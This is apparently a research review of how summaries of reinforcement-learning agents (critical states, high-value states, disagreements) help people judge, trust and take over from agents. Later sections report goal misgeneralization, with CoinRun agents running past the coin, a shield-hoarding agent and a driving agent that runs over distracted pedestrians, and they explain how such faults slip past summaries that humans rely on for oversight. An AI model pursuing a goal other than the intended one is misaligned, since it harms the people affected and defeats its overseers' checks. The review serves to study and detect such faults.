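The Frogger experiment in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to directly comparing high-value and decision-critical states. In that experiment, clips of only good or only bad moments misled people about the agents' ability. The researchers chose clips using four types of information: the value of a state, how consistently the agent acted there, how often it visited, and the most likely route from a low point in value to a peak. A peak is a state whose value is at least as high as that of every state the agent has reached from it in one step, and a low point is one whose value is at least as low. These peaks are local, so their values may be far below the highest in the game.

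None of the rules used the Q-range. The closest was certainty, which selects states where the agent nearly always took the same action. Such states count as critical under Huang and colleagues' entropy measure, but they may not have been critical in Frogger. The agents chose actions with a softmax rule whose temperature started at about 20 and then fell. Even at the start of training, an agent chose the better of two actions more than 99% of the time if their values differed by 100 points, a small difference compared with the 5,000 points a frog earned for reaching a lily pad. High certainty therefore probably shows that the agent had a settled preference, even if little depended on the choice.

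The table shows how far people's rankings of the three agents were from the true ranking, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Clips shown | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Value peaks | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Value low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half peaks, half low points | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Most certain choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Least certain choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
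| Half most certain, half least certain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Most visited states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Least visited states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half most visited, half least visited | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One run from a low point to a peak | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of certain choices gave people a better picture than value peaks or low points alone, but a mixture of peaks and low points did about as well. Between 36 and 50 people saw each type of summary, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. When people rated each agent's ability to reach advanced levels, the mismatch for the mediocre, far-sighted agent was 0.91 with certain choices, almost as bad as with value peaks. The study gives no clear reason to prefer either kind of state, but it suggests that summaries based on value extremes should show both peaks and low points.

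Mixing more types of clip did not help further. Summaries with one clip of each type left people with a poor understanding of the agent, possibly because half the clips showed rare situations or ones where the agent was unsure what to do. A single run from a low point to a peak did much better, with about as much footage as most of the other summaries. It shows how an agent gets out of difficulty, which people may not see from separate clips of the difficulty and the success.

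For the agent that avoided the river, the mismatch in absolute ratings was 0.98 or 0.99 under every rule. The researchers attribute this to its monotonous behavior, but it is at least partly a result of how they measure mismatch. Their measure compares the spread of people's ratings with the spread of the agent's results. This agent finished every game on level 1 with no lives left, so its results never varied, and even small differences between people's ratings would produce a mismatch close to 1.

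### Comparing two good agents

Critical-state summaries can hide the difference between two agents that act alike in the critical states. Suppose two drivers both handle B and C correctly, but one eases off needlessly on the empty road and earns 0.5 less per drive. A Q-range summary of either driver shows only B and C, so the two look equally good. Good agents are especially likely to produce matching summaries, because they tend to identify the same states as dangerous and act the same way in them.

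*I Don't Think So* introduces DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that selects states where two agents would act differently. One agent plays while the algorithm checks at each step what the other would do. When they disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement, and the first agent continues. Afterward the agents swap roles, because each tends to reach different parts of the game.

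There are usually far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by their consequences:

importance = |V(where the first agent ends up) − V(where the second agent ends up)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, after rescaling each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1. Looking several steps ahead avoids a problem with one-step scores. One driver may overtake on the left and the other on the right, and each agent's critic may give the other's choice a low value. If both cars still end up in the same place, the multi-step score for this disagreement is zero.

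The ranking therefore uses state values to judge how much a decision matters, so it shares some of the weaknesses of high-value states. Reward shaping changes the two final values by different amounts, so it can reorder the disagreements without changing either agent's behavior. The formula also leaves out rewards collected along the way. If one Pac-Man agent eats a ghost during its few steps and the other is still about to eat one, the second may end in the more valuable state, although the first already has the points.

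The researchers tested the method with 74 people and three Frogger agents whose average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who watched disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs.

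Part of this advantage may come from presentation, because DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on one screen from the same starting position, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers had to compare separate videos of different situations. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries also used the action gap, although Frogger has only four moves and none are duplicates. The action gap misses states with a single fatal move, so the original Q-range version might have done better against DISAGREEMENTS.

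A second experiment asked 45 people which of two highway agents showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question about the other pair, though not significantly. Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

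### Multiplying the Q-range by closeness to the goal

Some recent work combines the two notions in one score. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs instead of single states. They argue that the Q-range should count for more when the agent is close to its goal, and use state value to measure closeness:

score = Q-range × |V(s) / V(final)|

V(final) is the value of the goal state, and a run's score is the average over its states. The researchers collected runs throughout training, so the collection included good and bad ones, and looked at the five with the highest scores. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, these runs had an average reward of 207.13 and took 319 steps. The five runs ranked highest by Q-range alone had a reward of 116.87 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit.

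This shows that the score can find successful runs, but a developer could find them more easily by sorting all runs by reward. The study did not test whether people learned anything from the selected runs. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent also needs to see its failures, and a score that favors success tends to leave them out.

The ratio also gives strange results when values are zero or negative. The table applies it to three of the driver's states and a new one, E, in which she can avoid a serious crash only by steering into a hedge. The goal is worth 10. The last column uses another version the researchers tried, (V − lowest V) / (highest V − lowest V), where V ranges from −10 to 10.

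| State | Action values | Q-range | Ratio to the goal | Score with ratio | Score with rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: success nearly assured | 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| B: one right action | 6, −6, −6 | 12 | 0.60 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| D: failure nearly assured | −8.8, −8.9, −9.0 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| E: one way to limit the damage | 0, −9, −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

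Because the formula takes the absolute value, the skidding car in D counts as almost as close to the goal as the car on the empty road. State E scores zero although a wrong action there would lower the value by 9, so a summary based on this score would leave out a very important decision.

The problem is worse when all values are negative. In Acrobot, the other test, the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target and loses a point for nearly every step. Without discounting, a state 70 steps from the goal is worth about −70 and a state one step away about −1. If V(final) is −1, the ratio is 70 at the start and 1 at the end, so the states farthest from the goal get the most weight. If V(final) is 0, the ratio is undefined. Runs selected using the score were still slightly shorter than those selected using the Q-range, 68.8 steps against 70.0, but if the values were accurate, a preference for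 states close to the goal can't explain the difference.

The rescaled version handles negative values sensibly, but it produced almost none of the improvement in LunarLander. Its top five runs earned 120.59 and also lasted until the time limit. The large gain therefore seems to depend on the particular ratio rather than on closeness to the goal in general.

F and colleagues also took the best run under each score, forced the agent to choose a different action at each point, and let it continue from there. For the combined score, every alternative earned less reward in LunarLander and took longer in Acrobot. For the Q-range, some alternatives were better than the original run. This supports the claim that the combined score found better runs, but the result is expected, since a successful landing is harder to improve on than a flight that ran out of time. They acknowledge that the method offers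 less insight into a fully trained agent, because its runs are nearly all equally good.

### Summaries without clips

Clips suit cars, robots and games, but Amir and Amir note that they may not suit agents with nothing to film, such as a personal assistant. Footage of a team can also be hard to follow. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarizes how several agents coordinate their tasks. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about coordination better with these summaries than with a display of the team's three most common plans. They rated the summaries slightly more complete but no better in other respects.

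Another approach is to build an agent that bases its decisions on a short list of yes-or-no facts that people can read, called concepts. A driving agent might use "the car ahead is braking" and "the left lane is clear". Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to choose the list automatically. They call a concept decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions. Their algorithm measures the distance between two states by the largest difference in value for any single action:

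distance = largest |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| over all actions a

It then picks a fixed number of concepts so that the states the agent can't tell apart are as close as possible by this measure. If the largest distance between any two such states is ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy. This bound is very loose, since it equals 20,000ε when γ is 0.99.

The distance also counts differences in value that don't affect the decision. The first action is best in both A and D, and the advantages are identical, so the driver loses nothing by confusing them. But their action values differ by 17.8, which makes them farther apart than B and a state with action values of −6, 6 and −6. The distance between those two is only 12, although confusing them could cause a crash. If it can choose only one concept, the algorithm might pick one that separates good situations from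 bad and leave out the one that the driver needs to know when to brake. Comparing advantages instead would give a distance of zero between A and D. Raman and colleagues partly address the problem by requiring the chosen concepts to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the agent takes different actions.

In tests where the agent could detect every concept perfectly, the method beat the best of three simpler ones in four of five environments. Its advantage was 5% in the game Boxing, 44% in a simulator of blood glucose control, and 159% in CartPole, the largest gain. It did poorly in Pong. The researchers also simulated a person correcting the agent's mistakes about concepts, though a real person might not notice those mistakes. When half the concepts were corrected, agents using this method performed best in all four environments tested, by margins from 0.5% to 87%.

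## Whether critical states help people trust an agent the right amount

Most studies of policy summaries ask people to compare or describe agents. A passenger in a self-driving car has the more pressing task of deciding whether to take the wheel. She would eventually learn what the car can handle by riding in it, but Huang (2019) points out in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that this could take hours or days, during which she would be relying on a car she understands poorly. Showing her critical states might help her learn faster.

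### Raising trust and calibrating it

More trust improves a person's calibration only if she trusted the agent too little before. Suppose a driver believes her car handles 60% of emergencies, and a video raises her estimate to 85%. The video has improved her calibration if the car really handles 90%, but worsened it if the car handles 50%. To tell these cases apart, a study needs agents of different reliability, or one agent that is reliable only in some situations.

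Many reported gains are in trust alone. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the average trust score was 50.7 after people worked with a system that considered their trust when deciding whether to ask for help, and 44.9 after they worked with one that did not. The team also performed better with the first system, but the scores don't show whether people relied on it in the right situations. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports a similar rise in trust, from 4.36 to 5.54, among 37 people who supervised a computer-using agent through a special console instead of by conversation. The researchers treated the gap between people's confidence and their understanding as a separate question.

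What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of understanding or confidence measure opinions, and that these ratings may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. They recommend measuring behavior, such as whether people can predict the agent's next action or how well person and agent perform together. For trust, the obvious behaviors to measure are taking control from the agent and handing control to it. Researchers can judge calibration from these behaviors only by comparing them with what the agent would have done.

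### When a person should take over

Huang and colleagues compare the states the agent treats as critical with those the person considers critical. Nobody can write down the person's set in full, and it varies from person to person. They therefore propose showing the person the agent's critical states and what the agent does in each, and letting her make the comparison.

She does this first when deciding whether to use the agent. The agent may miss a critical state, as when a car does not treat a red light as one. It may treat a state as critical when it isn't, as when a car treats slowing down as crucial although there is plenty of room ahead. Or it may recognize a critical state and take the wrong action in it. Any of these errors is a reason to reject the agent. If she finds none and decides to use it, she then has to supervise it, and every state she encounters falls into one of three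 cases.

| State during use | What she should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She does not consider it critical | Leave the agent in control | She doesn't mind which action it takes |
| She and the agent both treat it as critical | Leave the agent in control | She has seen and approved what it does in such states |
| She considers it critical but the agent does not | Take over immediately | The agent has not learned that the choice matters |

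Their example is a car that treats three things as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One person refuses to ride in it because stopping at an empty crosswalk is a mistake. Another accepts it but notices that the summary of critical states doesn't include pedestrians crossing elsewhere, so she is ready to take over if someone steps into the road away from a crosswalk. Without the summary, pedestrians crossing at a crosswalk and those crossing elsewhere would seem equally dangerous to her, and she might take over every time or not at all.

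The table ignores the cost of taking over. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, include one. In their setup, a person can take control for a fixed number of steps at a cost c. If a takeover lasts one step and the agent then resumes, it is worthwhile when

Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, agent's action) > c

The left side cannot exceed the Q-range, so a one-step takeover is never worthwhile in a state whose Q-range is below c. With c at 1, the driver should leave the car alone on the empty road (A) and in the hopeless skid (D), where the Q-range is 0.2. In the emergency (B), taking over to brake gains 12 if the car would not have braked and nothing if it would have. The rule does not include the state value, which is a good reason to expect critical states to help with takeovers more than high-value states do. Longer takeovers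 complicate this, because small improvements can add up over many steps.

### What the argument assumes

Huang and colleagues assume that the person knows the task. They consider this likely for someone supervising a car or a factory robot, but less likely for more complex tasks. A person who doesn't know that bridges freeze before roads might see a car slow down on a bridge, count this as a spurious critical state, and reject the better driver.

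They also assume that she can generalize correctly from a few examples, which is hardest when the examples leave something out. In their driving study, ten clips represented the 1,000 most critical of 10,000 recorded states. If none of the clips shows a cyclist, the car may ignore cyclists, but it is also possible that no cyclist came by during the recording, or that a clip without a cyclist represents states that included one. Someone following the table would take over from a car that might have been safe.

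A low criticality score doesn't mean the agent will act badly either. The entropy score can rank the overtaking truck (C), where two of three actions are safe, as less critical than an empty road. Someone who sees that ranking could therefore think the car fails to detect the danger, even if it never changes lanes into a truck.

Huang and colleagues suspect that an agent whose critical states make no sense will fail outside its training environment, even if it does very well in training. But an agent with sensible critical states in training may also fail elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested what people conclude in that situation. They trained an agent in one room of a four-room grid and showed people ten of its runs. People then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually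 failed, and picked which of three videos showed what it really did.

| Runs shown | Picked the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Containing the lowest-entropy states | 15% | 64% |
| Starting from states reached by a separate exploring policy | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% in the first task. People who saw random runs or critical states did much worse, probably because they had watched the agent succeed and so chose the video in which it succeeded again. There were only ten people in each group, and the differences in the second task were not significant. The result is also better evidence about the source of the footage than about criticality, since neither the random nor the critical runs ever reached the test room. Frost and colleagues suggest that researchers could also select critical states from the exploratory runs.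 *Explaining robot policies* (2021) reports that critical states helped people understand a robot's policy faster when there were many possible states, while exploratory states worked better when conditions differed from training.

### Wrong actions and missing states in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of error. They used Pong, a paddle-and-ball video game, and divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a hand-assembled set of critical states: one correct, one missing a critical state, one with a spurious state, one with a mildly spurious state, and one showing a wrong action. The sixth group only read that the agent won 95% of the time. Everyone then rated the agent and said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which participants had judged truly critical.

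People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent much less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often in one of the critical situations and in a third situation that was only weakly critical. Missing and spurious states had no significant effect on the ratings. People shown sets with these errors took control somewhat more often in the critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

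This is a problem for the three-case argument, which depends on people noticing what is missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The study, with about twelve people in each group, could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

Even among people who saw the correct set, almost half said they would take control in a critical situation, although they had just watched the agent act correctly in similar ones. The summary had not given them enough confidence to leave the agent alone. However, Huang and colleagues describe no penalty for taking over, and without one it is reasonable to take over whenever in doubt. The study may therefore overstate how often people would interfere with a real agent.

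### Telling two drivers apart

In the second study, Huang and colleagues trained one driving agent for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The better agent crashed once per 700 time steps and the worse one once per 640. Although these rates are close, the worse agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle.

Sixty people each saw both agents through either a one-minute recording, a set of random states, or ten critical states per agent. To avoid repetition, the researchers sorted each agent's most critical states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. The better agent's critical states all looked reasonable. The worse agent's critical states included some spurious ones and came from simpler situations on average.

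People who saw critical states tended to say they trusted the better agent more, but this difference was not significant, and there was only slight evidence that the type of summary affected it (p = 0.1). They did agree significantly more with the better agent about which states were crucial (p = 0.01).

The effect on takeovers was clearer. Participants rated how likely they were to take control in seven critical situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. People who had seen critical states were also less likely overall to take control from either agent.

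The evidence supports the claim that critical states helped people tell these two agents apart. This is narrower than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that critical states raised trust and helped people calibrate it. People with well-calibrated trust would take over from the worse agent in the situations it could not handle, which included at least two of the seven, and leave it alone in the others. The significant result combines all seven situations, so people may have trusted the worse agent less in all of them. They were also less ready than the other groups to take over from it, which would be a mistake in the situations where it failed.

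The evidence may also be weaker than the study's statistics suggest. The degrees of freedom reported for the interaction between summary type and agent quality match an analysis of 840 separate answers (60 people, two agents, seven situations). Such an analysis accounts for differences in how readily people take over, but not for differences in how sharply they distinguish between the agents. The study also used only one pair of agents, and another pair might differ in ways that critical states do not reveal.

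### The missing comparison with high-value states

As in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments, no group in either study saw states chosen for their high or low value. The driving study could have included a fourth group that watched ten extreme-value states for each agent. The highest-value states would probably show open road, where both agents drive much alike, and the lowest would probably show crashes that neither agent could still avoid. If this group had told the agents apart as well as the critical-states group did, any eventful footage might be enough to distinguish them. Worse performance would be evidence that people learn from seeing decisions that matter. Researchers would also need to report how many states appear in both selections, because states close to other cars may be both low in value and critical.

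The Frogger study in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* offers some indirect evidence. Besides rating each player's ability, people marked the parts of the game where the player spent its time and where it needed practice. Judging where a player needs practice resembles deciding where to take over. The table gives the mismatch between people's answers and the agents' records, averaged over the three agents, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible).

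| Clips shown | Where it spends time | Where it needs practice |
|---|---|---|
| Value peaks | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Value low points | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Half peaks, half low points | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Most certain choices | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Most visited states | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Half most visited, half least visited | 0.28 | 0.16 |

On average, clips of choices the agent was certain about, the nearest equivalent to Huang and colleagues' entropy measure, were no better than clips of extreme-value states for showing where an agent needed practice. Clips that mixed common and rare states did best. Results varied widely between agents, however. The measure of where an agent needed practice also included only deaths from cars and water. The far-sighted agent lost 70% of its lives by running out of moves, so the measure left out its main weakness.

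### Newer studies of takeover and delegation

Menkes and colleagues tested summaries designed to help people decide when to take over from an agent. Their highway agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. They scored each possible summary by training a model on it and measuring how well the model predicted the agent's actions in other states. People watched a high-scoring or low-scoring summary of five runs, then saw pairs of driving scenes, each paused partway through, and chose the scene in which they would take over.

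People who saw the high-scoring summary made better choices (160 participants, p = 0.02) and more often recognized that the left lane was the problem. This tests calibration more directly than comparing two agents, because the correct choice depended on knowing where one agent failed. But the other summary was deliberately poor, so the result does not show that this method is better than choosing critical states. The score also counts correct predictions of what the agent does on an open road. Menkes and colleagues argue that this behavior is irrelevant to takeovers, because occasional needless lane changes on an empty road do no harm.

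In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied people deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent. In each of five rounds, people corrected an agent that collected colored balls in a grid, and the researchers then offered a replacement that best matched the corrections. Different groups watched the old and new versions on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group received every update without a demonstration. The analysis included 280 people.

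When the new version was worse overall, people who watched the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who watched the familiar board. Many people seemed to assume that their feedback must have helped, though the researchers had warned them it might not. The familiar board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

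At the end, people chose whether they or their agent would play for a bonus. The largest-difference group was the only one in which people who handed over control had significantly better agents than people who kept it, as should happen when trust is calibrated. That group was no more satisfied with the demonstrations than the others, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown the benefit. Ratings largely failed to show it in Huang and colleagues' driving study too.

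The researchers in this experiment picked starting boards where the return under the true reward differed most between two policies. These boards were neither high-value nor decision-critical states. Choosing boards this way works well for comparing policies in a simulator, but a developer whose reward is wrong would pick the wrong boards. The policy that is worse on average can also do better on the board with the largest difference, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

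### How often hard moments occur

A summary of critical states shows how an agent behaves when the stakes are high, but not how often those situations occur. People need both to judge the agent's overall reliability. Suppose ten clips each represent a different kind of emergency, and the car fails in two of them. A viewer who weights the clips equally will expect it to fail in 20% of emergencies, but the true rate depends on how common each kind is. The table assumes 200 emergencies in 10,000 drives and that the eight kinds the car handles are equally common.

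| How often each failing kind occurs | Share of emergencies the car fails | Failures in 10,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as often as each of the others | 2% | 5 |
| As often as each of the others | 20% | 40 |
| Ten times as often as each of the others | 71% | 143 |

All three cars would produce the same ten clips. Methods that remove repetition make this problem worse. Huang and colleagues' clustering, for example, shows one clip per cluster, whether the cluster contains 5 states or 500. Labeling each clip with the size of its cluster would help, but a slow emergency lasts for more time steps, so it would look more common than it is.

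Dramatic clips may distort people's judgment further. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues asked people to identify an agent from a summary of its driving. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to match it to other collision scenes, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. Amir and Amir had a similar concern about clips of Pac-Man being caught.

The Frogger researchers suggest adding overall performance figures and a short description of what each clip represents. Figures alone are not enough, because a 95% win rate doesn't show where the other 5% of games go wrong. In the Pong study, people given only the win rate tended to take control in critical situations more often than those shown the correct critical states. None of these studies tested clips and frequencies together. It is also unclear which figures would help most. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*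 (2026) lists as an open question whether measured reliability calibrates people's trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence.

How often a state occurs matters most when someone is deciding whether to use an agent at all. Once the car ahead has braked, the driver needs to know whether her own car will brake too, however rarely that situation comes up.

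## Finding agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent can handle every emergency correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. The delivery car's safe braking could not show whether it had learned to deliver parcels or to drive to red buildings. High-value states from its training routes would not show this either, because every training route ended at a red building where a customer was waiting.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

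*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. An agent that gets stuck or behaves randomly has instead lost its skills. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterward.

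CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin, can meet both conditions. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, were then tested with the coin in random places. They still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

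Success rates can hide the fault, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that collected the coin in 59.1% of levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. The paper attributes the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

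The reward in these experiments was correct, since only the coin earned anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples of agents that learned a wrong goal from correct feedback. One agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but earned no reward. It was trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

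Picking up a shield while monsters are chasing the agent may well be a critical decision, but an agent with either goal would do it. The states that distinguish the two goals come later, when nothing threatens the agent and it gives up very little by choosing a shield over an apple. A summary of critical states would probably leave these states out.

### When the critic and the actor disagree

A list of high-value states from CoinRun's training levels would show the agent close to both the coin and the wall, so it could not show which one raises the critic's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues tested this by comparing the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

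Removing the coin was a better test than mapping which parts of the screen contributed to the critic's value. The researchers' maps highlighted both the coin and the wall, so someone who saw only the maps could have concluded that the coin mattered. When two objects always appear together, a contribution from one of them does not show that the value would fall without it.

The next experiment tested whether the actor and the critic had learned the same wrong goal. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have been expected to stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to the near side. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at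 the wall.

The difference may arise because reaching the coin ended the level during training. The actor therefore never had to select an action once it was at the wall, and moving right had always worked until then. The critic had to predict how close the reward was, and the wall was a reliable sign that it was near. The critic's low values beyond the wall may also be poor estimates, since training included no such states.

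More recently, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that the actor and critic extract different types of information when they are separate networks. The actor benefits from training that encourages it to use information that applies across levels.

Scores from a critic may therefore misdescribe the actor. At the permeable wall, a Q-range based on the critic's values would suggest that the agent had a strong reason to stop, but the agent then carried on. Policy entropy avoids this problem because it comes from the actor, but it only shows how settled a choice is, not which goal it serves. A simple check is to compare the action that leads to the highest value with the one the actor takes. If they often differ, the critic's scores explain the agent's behavior poorly. An agent that always takes the action with the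 highest estimated value can't have this disagreement, but its estimates may still be wrong in new conditions.

High-scoring states can be more useful when a person compares two possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues used a method that produced two candidate rewards from unlabeled footage of 50 levels with moved coins, one for going right and one for getting the coin. Both fitted the training data. For each reward, the method then found an image that scored highly, so that a person could pick the image that showed the intended goal. After that single choice and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. Without the choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards collected it in 65.4%. The method is proprietary, and its developers report results from only one game. They report no study of how reliably people make the choice.

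### Generating states to look for weaknesses

In CoinRun, the researchers already suspected that the coin's position mattered. Rupprecht and colleagues developed a way to look for faults without first suspecting a particular one. Their method generates new images that an agent would rate as very good, very bad or decision-critical.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 frames of the agent's play, with some random actions mixed in, and trained a second network to compress each frame into 100 numbers and reconstruct it. Ordinary networks of this kind tend to blur small details, such as the ball in Pong, so the researchers gave more weight to the parts of the screen that influenced the agent and penalized reconstructions that changed the agent's outputs. When the agent played Pong from these reconstructions, it scored 14 points, the same as with the real frames, compared with −8 from an ordinary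 network's reconstructions. The method worked less well in Q\*bert, where reconstruction cut the agent's score from 64 to 31.

The researchers then searched for combinations of the 100 numbers that produced images with a chosen property. To find high-value states like A, the empty road near home, they raised the value of the worst action. To find low-value states like D, the hopeless skid, they lowered the value of the best action. To find states with a large Q-range, like B and C, they widened the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. They could also maximize the value of any single action.

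In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, the researchers generated images that maximized the value the agent gave to that action. Many of these images showed very low oxygen, whichever action they were generated for. Going up is the only sensible action in that situation, but the agent also gave high values to actions that a person could see were disastrous. The researchers therefore suspected that it had not learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

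The researchers trained an agent to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians, in a simulator where pedestrians crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated images of states for which the agent expected a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. This absence led them to suspect that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision would be. They tested it in an environment where people looked at their phones and stepped into the road, and the agent ran those people over.

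The test with distracted pedestrians confirmed the fault. The missing collisions alone were not strong evidence, because the image generator had learned from footage in which pedestrians kept out of the way. It may have been unable to produce a collision, whatever the agent's values were. The images were new. For example, 73% of them differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But an image can differ in many pixels without showing a new kind of event.

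The method also relies on the viewer noticing what is missing. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, people who saw an incomplete set of critical states did not rate the agent significantly lower. Rupprecht and colleagues knew the task well and interpreted the images themselves. They do not report how often the images raised false suspicions.

Whether these two agents had learned wrong goals is also debatable. The driving agent's behavior fits the goal of driving fast without regard for people, but the Seaquest agent may simply have lacked the skill to surface in time. For both agents, the images gave the researchers a reason to run the right test, which showed what the agent would do.

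### A blind spot shared by both kinds of score

Suppose a pedestrian looking at a phone steps in front of a car like the one in the driving test. The car can brake or drive on. The table compares the agent's estimate of each action's value with that action's value under the reward its designers intended.

| | Agent's estimate | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value of braking | 4 | 5 |
| Value of driving on | 5 | −100 |
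| Better action | Drive on | Brake |
| Q-range | 1 | 105 |
| Loss from driving on | 0 | 105 |

The agent drives on. By its estimates, the Q-range is only 1, far below the 12 of the emergency in B, so a summary of critical states would probably leave this state out. A summary of extreme values would leave it out too, because a value of 5 is unremarkable for an agent whose values run from −8.8 in the skid to 9.0 on the empty road. Both summaries miss the state because they rely on the same mistaken estimates, which a different formula for criticality would not correct.

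Scoring the state with the intended reward exposes the fault. The Q-range rises to 105, which puts the state at the top of the critical list. Its value under the agent's policy falls to −100, which also makes it the lowest-value state. A third measure, regret, finds the fault most directly:

regret = highest intended Q(s,a) − intended Q of the action the agent takes

Here the regret is 5 − (−100) = 105. If the car braked, the Q-range would still be 105, but the regret would be zero. A developer with little time could therefore use regret to skip the dangerous situations that the agent already handles correctly.

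The calculation requires a reward that correctly accounts for harm to pedestrians. In cases of goal misgeneralization, the designers already have one, because the training reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. They can apply that reward to what happens in the new situation instead of relying on the critic. But if the training reward left out harm to pedestrians, a score based on it would leave out that harm too.

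Someone must also find out what each action leads to, usually by trying both in a simulator and letting the run continue. The state also has to appear in the footage, and footage from a town where everyone waits for the traffic lights will not contain it, however well the developer scores that footage.

### Testing an agent with the human's reward

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the intended reward to design a kind of driving test for agents. One version calculates every state's best-minus-mean score under the human's reward and selects the states above a threshold. The tester then asks what the agent would do in each selected state, and the agent fails if any answer is not a best action under that reward. The test never uses the agent's own values, so errors in those values about which states matter cannot hide a fault.

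The experiments used small grid worlds, including an island where the agent had to reach a goal without entering the water. The critical-state test needed far more questions than the alternatives, and many were redundant because different states are often critical for similar reasons. Its accuracy also depended on careful tuning of the threshold. Another test kept only the states that gave new information about the agent's reward, which left just two on the island. It was more likely to pass bad agents than a third test, whose questions covered whole informative routes. No test of this kind can prove that an agent is safe, because an agent that acts partly at random might answer differently next time.

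Because people often can't write down their reward in full, the researchers also inferred it from choices between pairs of driving clips and built tests from the inferred reward. With simulated choices, the best tests classified every agent correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's choices was 72% accurate.

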